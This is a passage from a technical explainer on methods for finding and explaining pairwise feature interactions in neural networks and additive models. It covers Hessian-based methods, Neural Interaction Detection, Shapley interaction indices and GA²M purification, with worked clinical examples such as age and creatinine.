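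Yes-or-no features remain awkward even then. With a k of 10, the mixed derivative in the example is 1.75 for patients with one factor and nearly zero for those with neither or both. Integrated Hessians is steadier, but it also depends on inputs that no patient can have, such as a value halfway between "75 or under" and "over 75". As k increases, its off-diagonal entry for the ReLU formula approaches 0.121, compared with 0.175 for the smooth formula. The two networks make identical predictions for every possible patient, so this difference has no clinical meaning. The plain second difference is easier to interpret for yes-or-no features.

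Torop and colleagues criticise SoftPlus because it smooths every hidden unit separately, which can give more weight to some directions around a patient than to others. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a toy dataset with a different interaction in each of four quadrants: 5, 3, 12 and −10. A balanced estimate at the centre would be the average, 2.5, but SoftPlus gave that value only within a narrow range of k.

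Torop and colleagues' alternative, SmoothHess, smooths the network's output instead. It averages the output over random points around the patient, drawn from a normal distribution, and takes the Hessian of that average. The calculation needs only the gradients at those points. If the slope for age tends to be higher where creatinine is higher, the two features interact. The analyst chooses how far the points spread, and so how large a neighbourhood the result describes. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every level of smoothing except the smallest. Torop and colleagues also applied it to a network trained on spirometry, a test of lung function.

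The problem has no single accepted solution. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) uses SoftPlus only during the analysis. *H-Sets* (2026), which detects interactions in image classifiers, uses a different smooth approximation.

### Tests and medical examples

In 2021, Janizek and colleagues compared the time several methods took to calculate all pairwise interactions for 1,000 cases on a five-layer network. Integrated Hessians became faster relative to the other methods as the number of features rose from 5 to 500, because graphics processors can calculate a whole Hessian in parallel. With 500 features, an approximate version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages second differences over sets of the other features, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours. Hardware and approximation methods have changed since then, so these timings are mainly of historical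 interest.

They also tested accuracy with a procedure called remove and retrain. The simulated outcome was a weighted sum of 20 interactions among 10 independent features. Each method ranked the interactions, and the researchers removed them in that order by multiplying each one by random noise. After each removal, they retrained the network and measured its error, which should rise fastest for the method that ranks the largest interactions first. They repeated this for five types of interaction, including products and maximums. Integrated Hessians matched the Shapley-based methods and did better than the others on all five types. In a recent comparison by Gao and Sun, it placed 94% of the true pairs among the top 15.

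The remove-and-retrain data had no correlated features or separate main effects, so the task was easier than finding interactions in hospital records. Expected Hessians, a variant that averages the results over many reference cases from the training data, ranked interactions better than any single reference did.

Janizek and colleagues applied this variant to 298 patients from a Cleveland heart disease dataset. A small network trained on 238 of them correctly classified 87% of the other 60. A high maximum heart rate during exercise lowered the network's predicted risk of coronary artery disease, more so in men than in women. The network had also learned a negative interaction between being female and the number of major vessels with calcium deposits, so the deposits raised the predicted risk less in women. Janizek and colleagues relate this to the under-recognition of heart disease in women.

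This is weak evidence about medicine, because the dataset includes only 96 women and the analysis has no measure of uncertainty. The same network predicted a higher risk for patients without chest pain than for those with angina. Janizek and colleagues suggest that biased data or the way some features were encoded could explain this.

Their leukaemia example has a stronger check. They trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. Integrated Hessians showed a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which was more negative when a group of cancer-related genes was more active. The researchers then used separate measurements of each drug alone, which the network had never received, to calculate whether the drugs had strengthened or weakened each other in each sample. The interaction values were higher in the samples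 where the drugs had strengthened each other (p = 0.0002). This supports the interaction the network found for one drug pair in laboratory cells, but doesn't show that it occurs in treated patients.

### Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection finds interactions from a trained network's weights, without derivatives or further patient data. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) start from the fact that the last unit only adds up its inputs. Two features can therefore interact only if they feed into the same hidden unit, directly or through earlier units. If age and creatinine never do, their effects simply add.

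In most trained networks every feature feeds into every first-layer unit, so the method has to measure how strongly two features meet:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.
2. For each unit in the first layer, take the absolute weights of the two features and keep the smaller one.
3. Measure the unit's influence on the output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, and adding up the results for all paths.
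4. Multiply the smaller weight by the unit's influence, and add up these products over all first-layer units.

Using the smaller weight ensures that a unit contributes nothing if its weight for either feature is zero. Tsang and colleagues compared six ways of combining the weights, including several kinds of average, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

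The ReLU version of the example needs three hidden units: max(0, a), max(0, c) and max(0, a + c − 1), with output weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The first two units each use only one feature, so they add nothing to the interaction strength. In the third, both features have a weight of 1, so the strength is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

Here the strength equals the second difference, but small changes to the network can make them differ. If the third unit were max(0, a + c), it would equal a + c for every patient and the network would be additive. The strength would still be 0.7, because the formula ignores the constant inside the unit. If the unit's output weight were −0.7, the interaction would be negative, but the strength would still be 0.7. The method therefore ranks pairs to investigate but doesn't give the sign or size of the interaction for any patient.

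Hidden units can also cancel each other out. Tsang and colleagues give the example max(0, z) − max(0, −z), where z is a weighted sum of two features. This equals z, which is additive, but both units still add to the interaction strength. They consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice. Janizek and colleagues object more broadly that two networks can compute the same function but get different interaction strengths because their first-layer weights differ.

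Even so, the method did well on simulated data. Tsang and colleagues tested it on ten functions of ten features, with 30,000 cases each, and measured the chance that an interacting pair ranked above a non-interacting one. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for Friedman and Popescu's partial dependence statistic and 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees. In a separate simulation with 1,000 features, the chance was 0.984.

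Main effects are a common source of false interactions, because an ordinary network may use shared hidden units to represent them. Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each feature to absorb its main effect. For one of the ten functions, this raised the score from 0.85 to 0.996. For another, it lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.70, because the separate networks also absorbed most of a real interaction among three features. Correlated features can cause both false and missed interactions, as they can with other methods.

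### Averaging over groups of patients

Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, aim to give one interaction value per pair of features for the whole population, with an interval around it. By contrast, Integrated Hessians describes one patient at a time, and Neural Interaction Detection gives no measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Cui and colleagues approximate this with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random. Each selection gives a slightly different network, and the spread of their results measures the uncertainty. A linear regression alongside the network handles the main effects.

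For each pair, the analyst calculates the mixed second derivative for every patient and then has to combine the values. Cui and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- **The mean of the absolute values.** This cannot miss an interaction by cancellation, but it also adds up the noise in every patient's derivative.
- **The absolute value of the mean.** Noise tends to cancel, but so do real interactions with opposite signs.
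- **The group expected Hessian.** The analyst uses a clustering algorithm to divide patients into groups with similar features, takes the absolute value of the mean within each group, and averages these values in proportion to group size.

If the interaction is again +0.7 in women and −0.7 in men, with equal numbers of each, the absolute value of the mean is zero. If the groups separate women from men, the group expected Hessian is 0.7. But the clustering is based on overall similarity between patients, not on interactions, so the groups might mix the sexes, and the interaction would partly cancel. Cui and colleagues increase the number of groups until the ranking of pairs stops changing much, which took 11 groups in their main simulation.

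They count an interaction as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. To check this rule, they shuffled the outcomes in three real datasets 500 times, so that any interaction the method found had to be false. The table gives the average share of false interactions that counted as significant:

| Data | Absolute value of the mean | Group expected Hessian | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
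| California house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bicycle hire | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Building energy use | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

The group method's rate is close to the expected 5% in two datasets and almost twice that in the third. The mean of absolute values does badly because noise can only push it above zero.

The intervals also show when a high-ranking interaction is poorly measured. In the house price data, the strongest interaction was between the number of rooms and the population of an area, with an estimate of 1.53 and an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. The interaction between longitude and latitude ranked second, with an estimate of 0.90 and a narrower interval, from 0.24 to 1.56.

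The method depends on a well-trained network. Cui and colleagues added artificial interactions to the building data, which has only about 600 cases, and simpler methods were better at finding them. Many clinical datasets, including the Cleveland data, are no larger. A network that stops training early might also miss interactions that it could have learned. When Najafi and colleagues tracked the mean absolute derivative while a network learned from simulated loan data, the interaction between two features stayed near zero for the first 60 passes through the data and then rose sharply.

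The method uses derivatives only at the patients' own values, so it can miss interactions when the network saturates, as the XOR network does, or has ReLU units.

### Which networks the methods fit and what they cost

Calculating a gradient takes about as long as making a prediction, and calculating a full Hessian takes roughly as long as one gradient per feature. The table shows the computation needed to cover all 1,225 pairs of 50 features.

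| Method | Suitable networks | Gradient calculations per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | Any smooth network, or a ReLU network after smoothing | 50 for each point on the path |
| SmoothHess | Any ReLU network | 1 for each random point |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Fully connected networks only | None |
| Group expected Hessian | Smooth networks trained with dropout or another Bayesian method | 50 for each sampled network |

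With 50 points on the path, Integrated Hessians needs 25 million gradient calculations for 10,000 patients, similar to the number of predictions that Shao and colleagues' interaction score needs. The method works on many types of network. *Explaining Explanations* applies it to a language model, and *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers* applies it to a graph neural network, whose input includes connections between biological measurements.

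A hospital that already has a trained network may have fewer options than the table suggests. If the developers did not use dropout or another Bayesian method, the hospital would need a new network to use the group expected Hessian, and that network's interactions could differ from those of the current one. Neural Interaction Detection would still run on a fully connected network trained without a penalty on its weights, but unnecessary weights would be more likely to produce false interactions.

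## Splitting one patient's prediction into pair contributions

In the four-cell example, the log-odds of the patient with both factors are 2.5 higher than those of the patient with neither. A doctor may want to know how much of that 2.5 comes from age, how much from creatinine, and how much from the two together. Shapley interactions divide a prediction this way, using only the model's outputs. They extend Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the people who earned it.

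### From Shapley values to Shapley interactions

The method starts with a set function, v(S). This is the model's output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and all other features have reference values, or values from background patients. If the reference is the patient with neither factor, the example has four sets:

- v(no features) = −3.0
- v(age) = −2.0
- v(creatinine) = −2.2
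- v(age and creatinine) = −0.5

The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Age adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes after creatinine, so its Shapley value is 1.35. Creatinine adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes after age, so its value is 1.15. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that only Shapley values have in combination. The values add up to the whole difference in the prediction, a feature with no effect gets zero, features with equal effects get equal values, and when two models are added together, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two models.

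A Shapley interaction averages second differences instead of single effects. For features i and j, and a set T of other features that already have the patient's values, the second difference is:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average over every possible set T, where n is the number of features and |T| is the number in T:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) × |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

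Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) give an intuitive reason for these weights in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. If we treat the pair as a single feature and put all the features in a random order, the weight of T is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the pair.

The example has no other features, so the only possible T is the empty set and the index is 0.7. But 1.35, 1.15 and 0.7 add up to 3.2 instead of 2.5, because the two Shapley values already include the interaction.

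SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced, remove this double counting. They split the 0.7 into two entries of 0.35 and subtract one from each feature's Shapley value:

| | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Creatinine | 0.35 | 0.8 |

The diagonal contains the main effects, and each row adds up to the feature's Shapley value. In a medical example from the same work, systolic blood pressure interacted strongly with age. After the interactions were separated out, the main effect of blood pressure was nearly the same for patients with the same reading.

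### Why the same interaction can be 0.7, 0.35 or 0.175

The interaction score of Shao and colleagues gives this patient 0.7, SHAP interaction values give 0.35, and Integrated Hessians gave 0.175. All three describe the same function:

| Method | Age | Creatinine | Entries for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction score | Not given | Not given | 0.7 |
| SHAP interaction values | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.35 twice |
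| Integrated Hessians | 1.175 | 0.975 | 0.175 twice |

SHAP interaction values contain the whole interaction, split into two halves. Integrated Hessians splits each half between the two features again, so half of the interaction ends up in the self terms.

Doubling the Integrated Hessians entry gives the SHAP entry here, but only because the interaction is a simple product. For the ReLU network that makes the same four predictions, the Integrated Hessians entry was about 0.121, while the SHAP entry is still 0.35. With yes-or-no features, Shapley interactions use only combinations of values that the features can take, so they are the same for any two networks that agree on all of those combinations.

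The pair's total also depends on the reference. If the analyst replaces the single reference patient with background data split equally among the four cells, the total becomes 0.175, as in the residual table. Oh gives the general rule that a product term contributes its coefficient times the two features' distances from their averages, which here is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5. For a younger patient with raised creatinine, one of these distances is negative, so the total is −0.175. A negative value for one patient therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned a negative interaction.

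As in the earlier frailty example, conditional replacement can create an interaction in an additive model. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula showing that a correlation between the two features themselves is enough. Take the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For a patient with a value of 2 on both, each feature gets a main effect of 3.8, because a high value of one implies a high value of the other. The pair gets −3.6, which brings the total back to the model's prediction of 4. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that independent replacement avoids this problem, however strong the correlation.

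### Interactions among three or more features

Four versions of the Shapley interaction are in common use, and they differ in how they treat interactions among three or more features. Suppose the network adds another 0.6 to the log-odds when an older patient with raised creatinine is also frail, and that frailty has no other effect. A patient with all three factors then has log-odds of 0.1, which is 3.1 above the reference. If the explanation can include only single features and pairs, it has no place for the three-way 0.6, so each index puts it somewhere else:

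| Index | Age | Creatinine | Frailty | Age and creatinine | Age and frailty | Creatinine and frailty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1.55 | 1.35 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| k-SII | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

**The Shapley interaction index** gives half of the three-way term to each of the three pairs. Together with the ordinary Shapley values, these entries add up to more than the prediction, so they do not divide it up.

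**k-SII**, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced under the name n-Shapley Values, keeps the same pair values and corrects the single-feature values so that the total is right. When the explanation stops at pairs, k-SII is the same as SHAP interaction values, except that it gives each pair one entry instead of splitting its value across two. The correction can be confusing. For example, frailty gets −0.1 in the table, although it never lowers this network's predictions.

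**Shapley-Taylor**, the index that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, gives each single feature only the effect it has when all the others are at their reference values. It assigns the effects of interactions among three or more features to the pairs, so frailty correctly gets zero.

**Faith-Shap** (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the single and pair values that best reproduce v(S) over all sets of features, while matching the prediction for the full set exactly. It gives the same values as k-SII when only three features interact, but different values when four or more do. For example, each pair gets 1/3 of a four-way term under k-SII, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

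Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor using an example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1, but each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is close to this description. Shapley-Taylor gives each person zero, because nobody achieves anything alone, and has to give each pair +0.1 to reach the right total, which makes the poor cooperation look like teamwork. Shapley-Taylor is therefore easier to interpret when the reference patient is a meaningful starting point, and Faith-Shap is better for summarising the model's behaviour across many combinations of features.

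The interaction score of Shao and colleagues keeps the other features at the patient's own values, so it treats the three-way term differently again. The score would be 1.3 for this patient and 0.7 for a similar patient who is not frail. Fumagalli and colleagues call the 0.7 a pure effect, which excludes larger interactions, and the 1.3 a full effect, which includes all of them. Shapley interactions are partial effects because they include only a share of the larger interactions.

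Bordt and von Luxburg proved that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give identical values if the model contains only main effects and pairs and the analyst uses independent replacement. But they also found that real models can be far from this case, such as a random forest trained on income data that relied on interactions among many features. An analyst can check for interactions beyond pairs by also calculating k-SII with three-way terms. In the example, the value for age and creatinine would fall from 1.0 to 0.7, and a separate three-way entry of 0.6 would appear.

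### Exact and approximate calculation

The number of sets doubles with each added feature. The dementia network of Shao and colleagues has 29 features, so there are about 537 million sets for one patient. Computing v(S) for each set requires one prediction per background patient.

An exact calculation is still possible when the patient differs from a single reference patient on only a few features. Features on which the two match have no effect, so the analyst can leave them out. If the two patients differ on eight of the 29 features, 256 predictions are enough. This could help with hospital records, in which most diagnoses are absent for most patients.

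Decision trees allow exact calculation with far more features, because each path through a tree uses only a few and an algorithm can handle many sets of features at once. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes such an algorithm and applies it to a model of chronic kidney disease with 333 features. Estimating the interaction values accurately by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time, compared with almost two days for ordinary Shapley values. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) describes a later algorithm that calculates interactions among any number of features in a single pass through each tree.

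These algorithms do not work on neural networks, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of sets. There are two main approaches:

- **Random orders.** For Shapley-Taylor, the analyst puts the features in a random order, calculates the pair's second difference given the features that come before both, and averages the results over many orders.
- **Regression.** For Faith-Shap, the analyst calculates v(S) for a sample of sets and fits a regression with a term for each feature and each pair. The coefficients are the interaction values. With 29 features, the regression has 436 coefficients, so it needs at least several hundred sets.

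In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) reduce the computation by calculating the second difference in only two settings, one with the other features at the patient's values and one with them at their reference values. They then average the squares. For the frail patient, the two second differences are 1.3 and 0.7. Squaring removes the sign, but a large gap between the two second differences is a sign that other features are involved in the interaction.

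Sampling errors can look like interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which contains only one interaction, among a chosen number of features. With too few background samples, the estimates also included interactions among fewer features that did not exist. For a three-way checkerboard, these disappeared as the number of samples grew. For a seven-way checkerboard, the main interaction was easy to detect, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples.

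The values also vary with the choice of background patients, even when the analyst evaluates every set. When Oh repeatedly drew new background samples for the same random forest, the k-SII values of the true pairs had a standard deviation of about 31% of their mean. Repeating the calculation with different background samples is therefore a good idea before showing a patient's values to anyone.

The open-source Python library shapiq includes all four indices. It can calculate them exactly for small numbers of features, and it has seven algorithms for approximating interactions in any model. For tree models, it uses the single-pass algorithm. The analyst can choose independent or conditional replacement, limit the number of sets evaluated, and plot the results as a network of features. The older shap library has only one interaction index, which works only for trees. shapiq also includes exact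 values for 2,042 test problems, which researchers can use to check new approximation methods.

### Three-way XOR

A pair value can badly mislead when the real interaction involves three features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for three-way XOR, a function that is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no features are present and 0 otherwise. In this example, each feature is present in half of the background data.

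If any of the three features is unknown, the expected output is 1/2, whatever the values of the others. So v(S) is 1/2 for every set except the full one, where it is 0 or 1. The whole difference of +1/2 or −1/2 therefore comes from the three features together, not from any single feature or pair.

Aghilar and colleagues show that some indices give zero for every pair, while others give each pair +1/4 or −1/4. They place Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap in the first group, but their proof for these two indices applies only when the explanation includes three-way terms. If it stops at pairs, the formulas for Shapley-Taylor (Dhamdhere and colleagues) and Faith-Shap (Tsai and colleagues) give absolute values of 1/6 and 1/4, respectively. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the analyst includes three-way terms, and less on which index they choose.

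Zero for every pair is correct if the report also shows the three-way term. Without that term, three features that completely determine the output will seem to have no effect. The problem with values of 1/4 is that they suggest three separate pair interactions. Aghilar and colleagues call these spurious, which is a little too strong because a three-way interaction also makes each of its pairs interact under the formal definition, as Tsang and colleagues note. In XOR, the second difference of any two features is −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, and a single pair value cannot show this reversal.

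Exact zeros are probably rare in clinical data because they require each feature to be present in exactly half of the background patients, and most diagnoses are much less common. Aghilar and colleagues also say that their theorem is not a general impossibility result. A milder version of the problem could still occur whenever a third feature reverses an interaction, as in the earlier example, where the interaction was +0.7 in women and −0.7 in men.

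One proposal instead gives each feature three numbers, based on how much the feature reduces the prediction error when added to different sets of other features. The numbers measure what the feature contributes in every set, what other features can replace, and what it contributes only in combination. For XOR, they are 0, 0 and 1/2 for each feature, which correctly shows that none is useful without the others.

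### Substitutes and switches

The sign of a pair value is easy to misread too. In a model that scores how positive a text is, "bad" and "awful" each lower the score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction is therefore positive, even though the two words together lower the score. Tsang and colleagues suggest reporting the pair's joint effect instead, which would be 2.5 for the patient with both factors in the four-cell example. The joint effect includes the main effects, so it does not isolate the interaction.

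Even an analyst who reads the sign correctly cannot tell from a negative value whether two features replace each other or one switches the other off. This is the ambiguity in Oh's two alarm rules, which both give −0.25. To resolve it, Oh calculates three effects for each feature:

- **The standalone effect**, from putting the patient's value of the feature into background patients.
- **The in-context effect**, from replacing the feature in the patient with background values.
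- **The effect of the remaining features**, from putting all the patient's other values into background patients.

In both alarm cases, the feature has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of zero. The remaining feature has an effect of +0.25 when either feature is enough to raise the alarm, because it does the same job. Its effect is −0.25 when the alarm needs both features and the other one is low, because it prevents the alarm. Oh uses these differences to give each feature one of six labels:

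| Label | How the feature acts in this prediction |
|---|---|
| Inactive | It has no effect large enough to matter |
| Standalone | Its effect is about the same alone and in context |
| Amplified | The other features strengthen its effect |
| Redundant | Its effect is weaker in context, and the other features reproduce at least half of what it loses |
| Gated | Its effect is weaker in context, and the other features do not make up for it |
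| Reversed | Its effect in context has the opposite direction |

Age and creatinine are both amplified for the patient with both factors. Age, for example, adds 1.0 alone and 1.7 in context.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks trained on functions with known logic. The table shows how often each method identified the correct behaviour. The last column shows the results of applying nearly the same rules to k-SII values, using the total contribution of all other features as the effect of the remaining features.

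| True behaviour | k-SII single and pair values only | Oh's labels | Oh's rules applied to k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Amplified | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant | 0% | 74% | 89% |
| Gated | 0% | 76% | 73% |

The two zeros result from the test's design, since a negative sign alone cannot distinguish redundancy from gating. The last column shows that Shapley interactions contain most of the information needed to tell them apart, but not in the pair value itself. Real data gave a similar result. Oh trained a classifier to tell redundant features from gated ones in models of insurance, wine, house prices and bicycle hire. It was right 66% of the time when given each feature's Shapley value, main effect and interaction total, and 96% when also given the contribution of the remaining features.

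The labels depend on the threshold for counting an effect. With a threshold of 10% of the standard deviation of the output, labels from the fitted models agreed with labels from the true functions in about 95% of cases. With a threshold of 1%, agreement fell to between 60 and 70%, because small errors in the models were counted as effects. The labels also describe only what the model uses, so they can miss redundancy in the data. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees relied mainly on one of them, and in 72% of cases the copy was labelled inactive instead of redundant. The same could happen with urea and creatinine.

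Oh's method is slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact. For each case, Oh ranked all pairs and measured how many of the top ones were real, counting as many top pairs as there were true interactions:

| Method | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| SHAP interaction values for trees | 91% | 91% | Not available |
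| Oh's pair measure | 89% | 91% | 86% |

The gap was largest for the neural network and came mainly from functions with several interactions at once. When Oh averaged the values over many cases, all three methods ranked the true pairs first every time, while Friedman's H-squared did so only 15% of the time for the neural network. For a clinical network, it makes sense to find the pairs with k-SII and then apply Oh's rules to the same values to see how each feature acts.

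## Using a model whose pair terms are visible by design

Instead of extracting interactions from a finished network, an analyst can build a model from parts that are small enough to plot. A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per feature and adds up their values to get the log-odds. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added a limited number of two-feature surfaces and called the result a GA²M:

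log-odds = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The plots show the whole model, so a doctor could calculate a patient's prediction by hand, reading one value off each plot and adding them up. These models usually leave out interactions among three or more features because, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes, the number of terms grows exponentially with the size of the interactions.

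### Choosing the pairs with FAST

Fifty features have 1,225 possible surfaces, too many to fit and read. FAST, the screening method that Lou and colleagues developed, estimates how much each pair would improve the model without fitting its surface:

1. Fit the single-feature curves and calculate the residuals, which are the errors they leave.
2. For each pair, cut the range of both features in two, which divides the patients into four quadrants.
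3. Use the mean residual in each quadrant as a prediction, and measure the remaining squared error.
4. Repeat this for every combination of cuts, and keep the lowest error.
5. Rank the pairs by how low their errors are.

Suppose the outcome is the log-odds in the four-cell example and the four groups are the same size. The curves then leave the errors shown in the earlier residual table. The quadrants match the four cells, so they remove all of these errors.

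FAST is quick because it groups each feature's values into a few bins and stores running totals. With the eight bins that Lou and colleagues used, each pair has only 49 combinations of cuts. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and 11 true pairs, fitting the curves took about ten seconds, and FAST then ranked ten of those pairs at the top in less than a second. Additive Groves found all 11 but took almost a week.

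FAST needs a lot of data when there are many features. In a hard test with 1,000 interactions among 100 features, it needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) reports simulations in which FAST missed true interactions. One likely cause is that FAST cuts each feature only once, so when an interaction changes direction several times, opposite residuals cancel within a quadrant. FAST can also select false pairs, especially when features are correlated.

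After choosing the pairs, Lou and colleagues keep the curves fixed and fit the surfaces to the residuals. Across ten datasets, none of them clinical, adding the surfaces reduced error by an average of 16% for numerical outcomes and 19% for classification, compared with curves alone. Random forests, which can use interactions of any size, did only slightly better, at 17% and 21%. But some of the additive models had 1,000 surfaces, too many for anyone to read.

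### Explainable boosting machines and neural additive models

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from the open-source library InterpretML, is a widely used GA²M. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by earlier ones. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the algorithm trains on one feature at a time and takes very small steps, so the order of the features doesn't matter. Adding up the trees for one feature gives its curve.

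The analyst decides how many pairs to include. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives a default of three times the number of features for classification, which would be 87 of the 406 possible pairs in the dementia data of Shao and colleagues. It advises starting with more pairs than wanted and dropping the least important, because extra pairs tend to improve accuracy but make the model harder to interpret. Reports should also state the software version, because new training defaults in February 2024 may change the learned curves, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*.

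A neural additive model (NAM) replaces the trees with a small neural network for each feature. Its curves are usually smoother, but *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* favors trees for patient data because they can capture sudden jumps in risk that smoother models miss. Adding a pair to a NAM requires another small network with two inputs.

In *Visualizing Pairwise Feature Interactions in Neural Additive Models*, Steinparz, Hinterreiter and Streit (2023) include every pair and use a dashboard to manage the plots. With n features, there are n + n(n − 1)/2 plots for each outcome class, or 435 for 29 features. The dashboard can score each plot in three ways:

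- **Permutation importance** measures how much the predictions suffer when the inputs to one small network are shuffled. The other networks keep the original data, so shuffling age for its own curve does not disturb every pair that includes age.
- **Output range** is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the plot. A surface that runs from −30 to +30 probably matters more than one that runs from −1 to +1.
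- **Variance** measures how much the values in the plot vary.

A bar chart for each class shows the scores, and the user selects bars to display their plots. These appear in a grid with one column per class, sorted by score. Single features appear as lines and pairs as heatmaps, with the data points drawn on top. The points matter because a surface can get a high range score from an extreme corner that contains no patients.

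Steinparz and colleagues demonstrated the dashboard on data about flowers, penguins and house prices, and on the XOR problem. The dashboard supports only classification and doesn't show how much the surfaces vary between models trained from different random starting points. The scores also depend on how the model divides an effect between the curves and the surface, which is a weakness of all models of this kind.

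### One model with several possible plots

A pair surface can represent anything that its two single-feature curves can, so effects can move between them without changing any prediction. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. The table shows four ways to write the age and creatinine example, all of which give the same four log-odds:

| Plots | Constant | Age: 75 or under, over 75 | Creatinine: normal, raised | Pair: neither | Pair: creatinine only | Pair: age only | Pair: both |
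|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 0, 1.0 | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | −3.0 | 0, 1.7 | 0, 1.5 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| C | −3.0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| D | −1.925 | −0.675, 0.675 | −0.575, 0.575 | 0.175 | −0.175 | −0.175 | 0.175 |

A reader of the A plots would conclude that the two factors strengthen each other. The B plots suggest that they partly duplicate each other, and the C plots suggest that neither has an effect of its own. The range of the pair surface is 0.7 in A and B, 2.5 in C and 0.35 in D, so the dashboard's range score would differ too. Only the second difference of the surface is the same in all four, at 0.7.

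Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, solve this by moving as much as possible out of the surface. Their algorithm, purification, works as follows for the C plots, with equal weight on every cell:

1. Calculate the mean of each row of the pair table. It is 0.4 for younger patients and 1.75 for older ones. Subtract these means from the table and add them to the age curve.
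2. Do the same for the columns, whose means are now −0.575 and 0.575, and add these to the creatinine curve.
3. Repeat until every row and column has a mean of zero. With equal weights, one pass is enough.
4. Move the mean of each curve into the constant.

The result is D, whose pair surface is the residual table from the earlier section on predictions. Starting from A or B gives the same result.

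Purification gives a unique answer only after the analyst has chosen the weights. In the earlier example, raised creatinine is four times as common among patients over 75 as among younger ones. If each cell is weighted by its number of patients, the age curve rises by 1.16 and the creatinine curve by 1.20. With equal weights, they rise by 1.35 and 1.15. The choice of weights changes which feature seems to matter more, even though the model is the same.

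Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should follow the true distribution of patients, but this is rarely known. They compare equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a compromise that mixes the two. Equal weights give impossible patients as much influence as common ones, while observed frequencies are unreliable for rare combinations.

The choice also matters in real data. In models that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed a GA²M's curve for age, but it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function involved in many interactions. Different weights gave different blood urea nitrogen curves at values near 50. The changes were larger in boosted trees that learned curves and surfaces together. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific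 Ocean.

### Fitting a surrogate to the network

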